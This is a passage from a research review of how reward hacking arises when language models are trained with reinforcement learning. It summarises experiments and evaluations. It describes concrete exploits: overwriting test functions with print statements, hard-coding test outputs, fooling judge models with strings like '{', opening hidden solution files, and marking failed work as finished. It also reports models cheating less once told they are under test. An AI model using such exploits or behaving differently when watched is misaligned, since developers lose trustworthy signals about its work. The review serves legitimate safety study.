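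Mahmoud and colleagues plot the weak judge's own reward, which was higher than the panel's, but don't state its values. It peaked at the final checkpoint or the one before it, so it hadn't clearly stopped rising. The exploitation rate was already 39% in medicine and 63% in science at the first measurement, before much of the headroom had gone. The strong judge produced no upward trend in exploitation with the same model and questions, so the judge's quality explains the difference between the runs better than a shortage of headroom does.

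A second kind of failure occurred even with the strong judge. When judges compared medical responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The trained model's responses were nearly three times as long, more complete and less accurate. They satisfied only 43% of the rubric by weight, up from 29%, so the model had learned to exploit the rubric's omissions while more than half of the available reward was still unearned.

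*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports experiments that show more about what happens closer to the ceiling. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that determined the decision. The researchers could compute the correct features exactly, so they knew each explanation's true quality as well as its reward. The model started with a true score of 0.731 and trained for 150 steps with different verifiers.

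When the reward was a pass/fail check on the decision alone, it saturated almost immediately, and the model received no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The true score drifted slightly to 0.714, and the run showed no sign of turning toward an exploit.

The result was different with a graded verifier that checked whether the cited features guaranteed the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. On held-out tasks, the reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The padding already distinguished these runs from the others within the first third of training, so it was not just a late response to the reward ceiling.

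Other runs reached a similar reward without harm. One verifier couldn't distinguish between related features, such as different warning flags on the same request. In two runs with this verifier, the reward on training tasks finished at 0.961 and 0.975, and the true score rose to 0.844 and 0.806. These runs differed from the padded ones in the kind of mistake the verifier made, not in their final reward, which was near the maximum in all of them. The experiments covered one narrow task and short runs, so they neither confirm nor rule out the Qwen team's claim that a much more capable model would eventually find a way to exploit any fixed verifier.

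### Finished programs that pass every visible test

A saturated check can also hide large differences in quality. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) to build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that covered the features one at a time. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

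Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but weaker models scored much lower on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points among programs with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. Solution length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

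SpecBench tested finished agents and didn't train any models, so its results can't show whether saturation during training leads to hacking. It did include another kind of optimisation, in which an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and, in some settings, kept the version with the best visible score. More rounds didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

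One of these searches produced the study's most blatant exploit. Asked to write a C compiler, an agent instead stored the expected output of each visible test in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same search was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the lookup table because it scored higher, even though the real compiler still had nearly half of the visible reward to gain. This is the opposite of the situation described in the saturation argument.

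Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked alone but not together. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't handle columns from joined tables. Many of these cases look more like incomplete engineering than exploitation, so the gap between visible and hidden scores overstates reward hacking if the term means a learned exploit. The gap is better evidence that a perfect visible score is a poor measure of the remaining headroom for real improvement, especially in a large program.

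Making the visible tests harder by adding ones that combined features cut the gap for one database from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap for the C compiler by 25 points. The researchers interpret this to mean that richer tests help when an agent can solve the problem and lacks only the signal to do so.

### When a bonus becomes the main signal

Saturation could still redirect training if the reward has more than one part. Developers often add a small bonus for speed or brevity to the reward for passing. Early in training, the difference between passing and failing outweighs the bonus. Once nearly every rollout passes, the bonus may be the only part of the reward that still varies between rollouts.

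Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, provide the mathematics. They prove that when GRPO adds several rewards together, the correlation between one of them and the advantage depends on how much that reward varies. For rewards that are uncorrelated with each other, and for very large groups, it is

correlation = standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the total reward

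Their paper doesn't discuss saturation, but the formula applies to it directly. Suppose a pass earns 1, and a speed bonus unrelated to passing has a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Pass rate | Standard deviation of the pass/fail reward | Its correlation with the advantage | Correlation of the bonus with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
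| 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The bonus stays the same size but gains influence because the pass/fail reward has almost stopped varying. At a pass rate of 0.99, all the rollouts in a group of eight pass 92% of the time, and when they do, the bonus alone determines the advantages. GRPO turns the small differences in the bonus into a full-sized update, as it did with the length penalty in the earlier example. Under Dr. GRPO the update is small, but the bonus still sets its direction.

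Ichihara and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment where they trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability varied more, and GRPO improved it while making accuracy worse. A Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it returned a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation, and that sentence scored 0.99 for readability. The accuracy reward hadn't saturated, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't test it near a ceiling.

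MO-GRPO, their proposed remedy, normalises each reward separately before adding them, and *GDPO* (2026) takes a similar approach. This stops one reward from dominating another merely because it varies more. It wouldn't solve the problem at saturation, because when every rollout in a group passes, the pass/fail reward still contributes nothing after normalisation, and the bonus still determines which rollouts are reinforced. Separate normalisation could even strengthen the effect of a minor bonus earlier in the run, since it gives each reward roughly equal influence unless the developer adds weights.

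A model that earns a speed bonus by finishing the same work faster is doing what the bonus was meant to encourage, which isn't reward hacking. But the model may also learn shortcuts that save time on the training tasks and make it less dependable elsewhere.

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, compared four reward designs on automatically generated computer-security tasks. All four rewarded verified success. The simplest included only that and a small penalty for malformed commands. The other three added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds of interaction, a much smaller bonus for using less time, or both. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with each reward and tested it regularly on held-out tasks.

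| Reward | Held-out success at the selected checkpoint | Held-out success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% (step 200) | 83% |
| Success and fewer rounds | 90% (step 400) | 75% |
| Success and less time | 90% (step 300) | 87% |
| Success, fewer rounds and less time | 87% (step 200) | 79% |

Held-out success fell in every run while success on the training tasks stayed high. The final result was 8 points lower with the round bonus, whether the researchers added it to the success reward alone or to the version with the time bonus. With the round bonus, the model often tried familiar solutions before checking whether they suited the task. One would expect this if a secondary reward gained influence as the main reward levelled off. But each percentage comes from 100 test runs, so an 8-point difference between two of them has a standard error of about 6 points.

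Normann and colleagues attribute the general decline to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training tasks. The run that rewarded success without either bonus supports this explanation, because its held-out score also fell, from 88% to 83%, although the verifier checked directly whether the model had achieved the goal. An overfitted model still accomplishes its training tasks, unlike one that hacks its reward, so falling held-out scores alone can't show that a saturated reward has led to hacking.

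## The view that exploits spread where honest success is scarce

According to the scarcity argument, an exploit spreads when honest attempts rarely succeed. If the model can already do a task, most honest rollouts pass, so an exploit that also passes has little advantage over them. If the model almost always fails the task, the exploit may be the only rollout in its group that gets a reward. On this view, large honest headroom on hard tasks is the warning sign for hacking, and saturation protects against hacking as long as it comes from honest solutions.

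Suppose one rollout in a group of eight uses an exploit and passes. If the seven honest rollouts all fail, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO. If six of the seven pass, it gets only +0.38, and so does each honest pass. If all seven pass, all eight rewards are equal and the exploit's advantage is zero.

The scarcity of honest success matters even more when an exploit is unreliable. If an exploit works half the time and honest attempts work 10% of the time, the exploit earns more reward on average, and training favours it. Once honest attempts work 80% of the time, training favours them instead. An exploit that always works earns at least as much reward as honest attempts, but its advantage shrinks as honest success approaches 100%.

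The argument contradicts the stronger version of the saturation view, which holds that hacking becomes more frequent near the reward ceiling. If hacking spreads because honest success is scarce, it should fade, or never start, on the tasks a model learns to do honestly.

### Two small models with write access to their tests

The main experimental support comes from Wu and Tang, who trained two small models that could overwrite the function that tested their LeetCode solutions. The main runs used medium and hard puzzles. The prompt contained the problem description and the function's signature but not the tests. Each of the 200 training steps drew 16 rollouts for each of 16 puzzles.

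Honest reward was scarce in this setting. After training without write access, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of held-out puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B solved 6.8%. With write access, both models went through three phases.

| Approximate steps | What the models mostly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Rewrote the tests as real checks, with expected answers they had made up | Most solutions failed the model's own tests |
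| 10–25 | Tried to solve the puzzles | Few solutions passed |
| 25 onward | Replaced the checks with print statements | Successful hacks came to dominate |

In one early rollout, Phi-4-mini wrote a function that checks whether two strings are one edit apart. One of the tests it added expected false for "abc" and "abdc", which are one edit apart. The rollout earned only the 0.5 for compiling, whereas rollouts in the last phase earned the full 3.5 with print statements.

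The exploit share *x* was therefore high from the start, but the exploit acceptance rate *f* was low, so training initially reduced tampering. Tampering later returned in a form that almost always worked. The three phases appeared in both models across five random seeds.

Wu and Tang argue that the models returned to exploiting because honest solving earned too little reward to sustain it. They also suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what a passing output looks like, and that this led to a better exploit, but they didn't test this.

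A simpler possibility is that a few rollouts kept tampering and one happened to print a message instead of running a check. That exploit works on any puzzle, so it would beat honest work that succeeds 15%, or even 60%, of the time. The scarcity of honest success would then affect how long tampering lasted, and so how long the model had to find the exploit, as well as how quickly the exploit spread, but part of the timing would be chance.

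Scarce honest success wasn't enough by itself to make hacking common. Wu and Tang trained models without write access, then gave them access at test time. The hack rates were only 2.5% for Phi-4-mini and 1.9% for Llama, even though both models failed most of the puzzles. Hacking became common only in models that had earned reward for it during training.

Scarcity of honest success also doesn't explain the difference between the two models. Llama solved fewer than half as many puzzles honestly as Phi-4-mini, yet its hack rate after training with write access was lower, at 78.9% compared with 99.9%. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence against the argument, but it suggests that honest success is only one of several influences on the hack rate.

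### Easier puzzles and capped honest reward

Wu and Tang first tested whether scarcity was the cause by training on easy and medium puzzles, which made honest reward easier to earn. Phi-4-mini kept solving puzzles honestly and never returned to hacking during the run, but Llama, whose honest success rate remained lower, did.

This result fits the scarcity argument well. Easier puzzles should also have helped the crude exploit from the first phase, because a model is more likely to pass its own tests when the puzzle is simple. Even with that help, hacking didn't take over in Phi-4-mini. But the comparison involves only two models, and their results differed.

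Wu and Tang then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Starting from the easier puzzles, they tried caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of 256 rollouts. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking start earlier in both models, including Phi-4-mini, which had stayed honest without a cap. They conclude that the relative reward for honest work and hacking drives the return to hacking.

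However, the cap reduces the ratio of honest passes to hacks that training reinforces, as well as the supply of honest reward, because it limits honest passes but not accepted hacks. Suppose a step produces 100 honest passes and 20 accepted hacks. Without a cap, training reinforces five honest passes for every hack. With a cap of 50, the ratio falls to 2.5 to one. With a cap of 10, training reinforces two hacks for every honest pass, even though the model solves the same number of puzzles in all three cases.

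The cap may also distort the advantages. In a group of 16 honest rollouts with eight passes and eight failures, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If the algorithm calculates these advantages and then drops all but one of the passes, the remaining advantages add up to −7, and the update tends to discourage honest attempts in general.

If the algorithm instead drops the passes before calculating the advantages, any accepted hack in the group receives a larger advantage because success is rarer among the remaining attempts. In a group with eight honest passes, one accepted hack and seven failures, dropping every honest pass would raise the hack's advantage from 0.88 to 2.65. Wu and Tang's description fits either procedure.

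Over a longer period, the cap does create real scarcity, because a model that learns less from its honest passes improves more slowly. But the experiment can't separate this effect from the immediate bias toward hacks. A useful control would drop equal proportions of honest passes and accepted hacks. If hacking still returned earlier, the bias toward hacks couldn't be the reason.

The cap experiment therefore supports the general claim that weaker reinforcement of honest work lets hacking take over sooner. The run with easier puzzles is better evidence that task difficulty matters. Wu and Tang mention the five seeds only for the three-phase pattern, so the results for each cap and for the easier puzzles may come from single runs.

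### Harder games and finished models

Other evidence comes from models that have finished training. It can show whether models hack more on harder tasks, but not whether training on those tasks caused the hacking.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built text games with exploits that software can detect. The model uses a set of tools to play and can browse a simulated file system. In the difficulty experiment, the file system contained a file with the solution and a copy of the game's source code with a deliberate bug. For example, the bug in Wordle pads a short guess with letters from the secret word. The software records a hack whenever the model opens the solution file or uses the bug.

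The researchers tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three games with five difficulty levels each.

| Game | What made it harder | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Fewer guesses | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | More disks | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | More random moves to shuffle the board | 5 | 50 |

For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. This repeated trend is more convincing than any individual rate, because each combination of model, game and difficulty level had only ten runs. With ten runs, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

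Harder versions of two of the games also take longer, which gives a model more opportunities to find an exploit. The Tower of Hanoi needs at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. Wordle is a better test in this respect because its harder versions have fewer turns. In one game with only two guesses, the model read the source code, noticed the bug and decided to use it, then also searched for a file containing the answer.

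In another Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues hid the solution file in increasingly obscure places, and the hack rate fell. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 always opened the file when the prompt gave its location and never did at the harder levels. A hard task is therefore more likely to lead to hacking when an exploit is easy to find.

Pressure to win affected the hack rate much less than difficulty did. Prompts that promised rewards, or warned that the model would be replaced if it lost, barely changed the rate overall, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure. High stakes alone therefore don't explain the effect of difficulty.

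In a series of ten Wordle games with memory carried over, models often played several games before their first hack, then almost always hacked again. The models were not trained between games, so their behaviour changed within a single context. This suggests that discovering an exploit can matter as much as having a reason to use it.

A given model hacked more on harder games, but weaker models didn't consistently hack more than stronger ones. On the wider benchmark of 21 games, the correlation between a model's average hack rate and its win rate without hacking was about +0.3 across 12 models, and close to zero when the weakest model was excluded. If honest success alone determined hacking, the models that won most often without hacking should have hacked least.

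### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) is a more extreme test because it makes honest success impossible. It changed the tests in two established coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. One version changed the expected result of a single test. The other kept the original test and added a second with a different expected result for the same input.

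The researchers instructed models to follow the description when it conflicted with the tests. A correct solution would therefore fail the tests, so any pass must be a cheat. Each version of the benchmark had 349 software tasks from SWE-bench and 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. The researchers removed any software task where the original repair or the unchanged code passed the altered tests.

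With *s* at zero, the pass rate is *xf*. GPT-5's results varied greatly, though cheating should be common on all of these tasks if scarcity were enough to cause hacking.

| Tasks | Condition | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one test changed | Strict prompt | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Looser prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt and an option to stop | 9% |
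| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Loose prompt | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 1% |

The strict prompt told the model to stop and explain any flawed tests rather than write code to get past them. The option to stop let the model end the task by asking for human intervention. This option cut cheating by OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

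Honest success was impossible in every row of the table, yet the cheating rate ranged from 1% to 92%. When honest success is scarce, an exploit can be the only way to pass, but whether a trained model uses it also depends on its instructions and on whether it has an acceptable way to give up. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, giving up gets the same zero reward as a failed attempt, so training gives the model no reason to prefer giving up.

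Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across the models they tested from 33% to 38% on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. They suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But repeated submissions also give a model more chances to make a cheat work, so the increase doesn't establish that models became more inclined to cheat.

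On SWE-bench, models cheated more on the impossible versions of originally easy tasks, which seems to directly contradict the scarcity argument. The researchers suggest that a model may need to understand a difficult codebase before it can take a shortcut.

The conflict is only partial, because honest success was impossible on every altered task, whatever its original difficulty, while cheating was harder on the originally harder tasks. A model that cheats without changing the test files must still pass all the unaltered tests, which may require most of the real repair. The benchmark counts only successful cheats, so harder tasks could have lower cheating rates even if models tried to cheat on them just as often.

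The scarcity argument applies only when the exploit stays easy as honest work gets harder. A model that can overwrite the tests can pass any LeetCode puzzle with a print statement, but a subtle workaround in a large codebase may be nearly as hard to write as the repair itself.

### Impossible-task results from 2026

Anthropic runs its own tests with impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the results, gives the following hack rates for two of the company's 2026 models.

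| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No instruction against hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a graphical interface | Instruction against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every condition, but it still hacked on more than a third of the coding tasks when it wasn't told not to. These rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench because the tasks and prompts differ. Anthropic has since released several newer models.

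*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from honeypots, which are tasks with a tempting shortcut built in. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Because a honeypot may still have an honest solution, these figures don't show how the models behave when there is none.

### From evaluation to training

A model's behaviour in an evaluation may not reflect what training reinforces, because finished models can respond to signs that they are being tested. In one honeypot, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2 but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. A low cheating rate on an obvious test could therefore understate how often a model hacks elsewhere.

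Beliefs about oversight can also affect more realistic work. *why do models task game*, a 2026 analysis, examined DeepSeek v4 Pro on a task that required making a dashboard render in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance. Most models succeeded only about a third of the time. The instructions were to revert the changes and leave the proposal as a draft if the attempt failed. The automated checks didn't test speed or appearance.

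In one run, DeepSeek's model reduced the time from 267 to 224 milliseconds while keeping the display intact. It considered several changes that would damage the display and twice reverted such changes. Late in the run, after noting that it had spent too much time on the task, it chose a version that took 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7% of the original output, and marked the work as ready.

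The run shows that repeated failure can precede a hack, but this behaviour occurred in only 2 of 77 runs. The model also repeatedly mentioned the missing checks in its reasoning. Difficulty was only part of the explanation, since according to the analysis the model's behaviour also depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success.

Training may well have shaped these responses, but an evaluation can't show which training tasks did so. A model could learn to hack on easy tasks with weak tests, then use the same methods on hard tasks after deployment. The evaluations by Roth and colleagues support a link between task difficulty and the use of exploits, but only training experiments can show whether scarce reward makes exploits spread.

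Another difficulty is that hard tasks are more likely to be broken, as the Qwen team found, so hacking on them may result from poor design rather than the model's lack of skill. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training tasks that presented a login screen without supplying credentials and rewarded the model for guessing them.

A broken task is the extreme case of the scarcity argument, because honest success is impossible. In practice, though, a developer can repair a broken task, while a sound task that is too hard may become solvable with more training. The Tower of Hanoi and 15-puzzle experiments help separate the two cases, because the harder versions still have honest solutions. Wordle with two guesses is closer to a broken task, since even a perfect player usually needs luck to win.

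The training evidence also comes from small models with an unusually open exploit. Wu and Tang chose Phi-4-mini and Llama partly because both predated the routine use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and such training beforehand could have influenced the results. They also trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, from a later family that had already received such training. These models reached final hack rates of 79.0% and 75.2%, so hacking wasn't limited to the older models. However, Wu and Tang didn't repeat the tests with easier puzzles or capped reward on the Qwen models.

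Frontier models can solve far more LeetCode puzzles honestly than these small models can, so scarcity of honest success would matter in frontier training only on harder tasks. This is plausible because developers often filter out easy tasks. But where developers lock the tests, the available exploits may be less reliable and harder to find than a print statement. Lyu and colleagues compared hard and easy mathematics problems graded by exploitable judge models, which tests the argument with a different kind of exploit.

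On both the scarcity and saturation views, hacking occurs on tasks the model does not solve honestly. Suppose a model can honestly solve 400 of 1,000 tasks early in training and 900 later, and an exploit works on all the rest. On the scarcity view, the risk of hacking falls as the number of unsolved tasks drops from 600 to 100, while on the saturation view it rises because those 100 tasks hold nearly all the reward the model has left to gain.

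## The view that an exploit's starting frequency and the training recipe decide

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only if the model attempts it and the verifier sometimes accepts it, however much reward is left to gain. Researchers who reason this way look first at an exploit's propensity, which is how often the model attempts it before the run begins, and at its acceptance rate *f*. The product of the two is the exploit's exposure, the rate at which it earns reward at the start of the run.

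Suppose a model attempts a reliable exploit in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, and an unreliable one, which works half the time, in 1 of every 100. With 256 rollouts per training step, the reliable exploit is rewarded about once every 39 steps and the unreliable one more than once per step. The unreliable exploit will probably spread first, whether honest work passes 10% of the time or 30%. The training recipe, including the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of the tasks, then affects how fast it spreads. On this view, the reward level is at best a secondary predictor of hacking.

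### Predicting which exploit comes first

In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues published the most direct test of this idea. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems with a judge model as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of exploit that had fooled such judges in earlier work, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and bare claims that the answer is correct.

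The model wrote these exploits in only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled before training. At that rate, even a judge that accepted all of them would reward an exploit only about once every 36 steps. The researchers therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the model (training it to imitate examples) on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with exploit strings. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three versions of the model so that every exploit appeared at every dose. A given judge accepts "{" equally often from all three versions, but the versions write it at very different rates, so the design separates how often the model writes an exploit from how often the judge accepts it.

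Before training, the researchers measured propensity by taking 4,000 samples from each version of the model on hard problems and 4,000 on easy ones, and measured *f* by testing each exploit string on 471 problems. They then did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four core runs covered every combination of four judges, three versions of the model and two pools of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no planted exploits. The researchers dated onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations, ten steps apart, at which an exploit's share of outputs was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level. They counted only wrong outputs that the judge accepted.

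An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs, and the first to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. In five of the 12, that exploit had neither the highest propensity nor the highest acceptance rate.

The researchers also used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each score separated the exploits that took hold from those that didn't. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploit that took hold above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

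| Score computed before training | First exploit named correctly, of 12 runs | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank exploits | 0.379 |

The AUROC of 0.974 is weaker evidence than it seems. The 24 runs had 14 exploits each, making 336 cases, and the exploit took hold in only nine of them. Many of the others were easy to rank low because one of the four judges accepted almost none of the strings, which helps explain why the acceptance rate alone reached an AUROC of 0.937. The 12 correct predictions of the first exploit are stronger evidence because they required choosing among exploits competing in the same run.

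The score of 0.379 for judge accuracy is below chance, so models tended to exploit the more accurate judges. One of these was the judge that Huang, Zeng and colleagues had fine-tuned to recognise more correct answers. It was right on 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original judge. But models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three hard-problem runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

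The 14 planted exploits together took up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more contamination than most real datasets would contain. The researchers therefore added six runs with only two planted exploits each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one exploit was more common and the other more acceptable to the judge. The table gives exposure as the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, for one of the two runs with each pair.

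| Planted exploit | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 0.61 | 3.33 | First, at step 60 |
| Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 0.90 | 1.35 | Never took hold |
| "{" | 2.46% | 0.69 | 4.33 | First, at step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 0.86 | 1.46 | Second, at step 50 |
| Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 0.90 | 3.23 | First, at step 60 |
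| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 0.30 | 1.43 | Never took hold |

Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would come first in all six runs. The claim about theorems did not come first when the model rarely wrote it, but did when the model wrote it more often, even though the judge was the same both times.

In the main runs, doubling an exploit's exposure roughly halved the time to onset. The researchers' fitted curve gives about 138 steps for an exploit that starts with two rewards per step and 68 for one that starts with four. No exploit took hold with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step, and each one that did take hold received between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. An exploit therefore seems to need a few hundred rewards before it becomes common at this scale.

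Exposure measured before training predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, another exploit took hold later, and the judge accepted it more often than the first. Three of these later exploits, all in runs with two planted exploits, had started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a more reliable exploit can earn an above-average reward. A rising pass rate can therefore change which exploit training favours, even if it did not help start the hacking.

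### Hard problems and the starting pass rate

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether difficulty matters by pairing 12 runs on hard problems with 12 runs on easy ones, using the same judges and versions of the model. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. In the other five, it took hold on neither. If difficulty made no difference, the probability that all seven pairs would differ in the same direction would be about 1.6%.

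The judges accepted the exploits equally often in both pools, at 14.7% of attempts. But early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of all responses on hard problems, compared with 61–67% on easy ones. Because GRPO gives rare successes within a group a larger advantage, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones. It would still receive roughly twice as much without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO.

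High exposure couldn't make up for this difference. On easy problems, some exploits started with as many as 9.4 rewards per step, nearly five times the lowest level that led to onset on hard problems in the main runs, but never took hold. The researchers therefore tried a second score that includes the starting pass rate *p*:

expected-advantage score = propensity × (*f* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

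The score is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit more often than the model's average response. For an exploit with an acceptance rate of 0.6, the factor that multiplies propensity is 1.0 when the starting pass rate is 0.2 and −0.1 when it is 0.65. If the model attempts the exploit equally often in both cases, the exploit still earns more reward than the average response in the first case and slightly less in the second.

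This score reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure, so headroom adds information. Most of the improvement came from ranking the unsuccessful exploits on easy problems lower. Among hard problems alone, the two AUROCs were 0.988 and 0.984. The pass rate therefore helped predict whether a set of problems was vulnerable, but nearly all the accuracy in predicting which exploit would spread there came from exposure.

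Exploits spread where the pass rate was low, which supports the scarcity argument over the stronger saturation argument. But around two thirds of responses to the easy problems were accepted at the start, well short of saturation. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the contrast.

The study has other limits. It used one small model, and the main runs with exploitation began from only three fine-tuned versions of it. The researchers could detect only the 14 kinds of exploit they already knew, and a larger model might invent others. Planting exploits also differs from a model developing them by itself. None of the three control runs showed any exploitation in 300 steps, which fits the theory but doesn't explain how natural exploits become common enough to spread. The evidence for a causal effect of the planted dose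 was only suggestive on its own (*p* = 0.056), because all the successful exploits in the core runs belonged to four kinds.

### When hacking takes over under different recipes

While Lyu and colleagues compared exploits under a nearly constant recipe, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva studied two loopholes under many recipes in *SimHack* (October 2026). Their dataset contains 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, with 33 settings and more than 19 million rollouts. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and varied the learning rate, the number of rollouts per problem and the order of the problems.

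In most of the runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function. A model could replace the check by defining its own run_tests(), much as in Wu and Tang's experiments. In the other 20 runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and code that passed only those examples earned full reward. The researchers defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts were hacks, a much later stage than the 5-point rise in the study by Lyu and colleagues.

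The initial hacking rate didn't determine onset. A model that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach the halfway mark than one that rarely hacked. Even with the same starting model, onset varied between training recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe. It tended to come earlier with more rollouts per problem, as one would expect if a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit.

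The kind of hack mattered as well as its frequency. In the runs with visible examples, many early rollouts that passed only those examples were ordinary wrong programs. Clear cases of hard-coding the expected answers were much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. A likely reason is that hard-coding works on any problem with visible examples, whereas a wrong program that happens to pass is little help on the next problem.

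Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to account for these influences. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws rollouts for the problems the recipe schedules and scores them relative to their group, as GRPO does. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not sampled, using estimates from real runs of how much reinforcing a hack on one problem makes hacks more likely on others. Repeating the simulation many times gives a distribution of onset steps.

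The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight recipes for the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset step were off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85, where 1 would mean SimHack ordered the recipes perfectly from earliest to latest. For comparison, the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of five others. The error was 23.5% and the rank correlation was 0.67, so a lot of the variation in onset is due to chance.

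Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which had a lower learning rate. This would happen if the recipe's typical run never reached the halfway mark, because the researchers then recorded the last training step as the onset. The average error over the other seven recipes was 12.9%. SimHack requires earlier runs with the same problems and loophole, so it can compare recipes for a known exploit but can't warn of an unknown one.

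### Starting with easy problems

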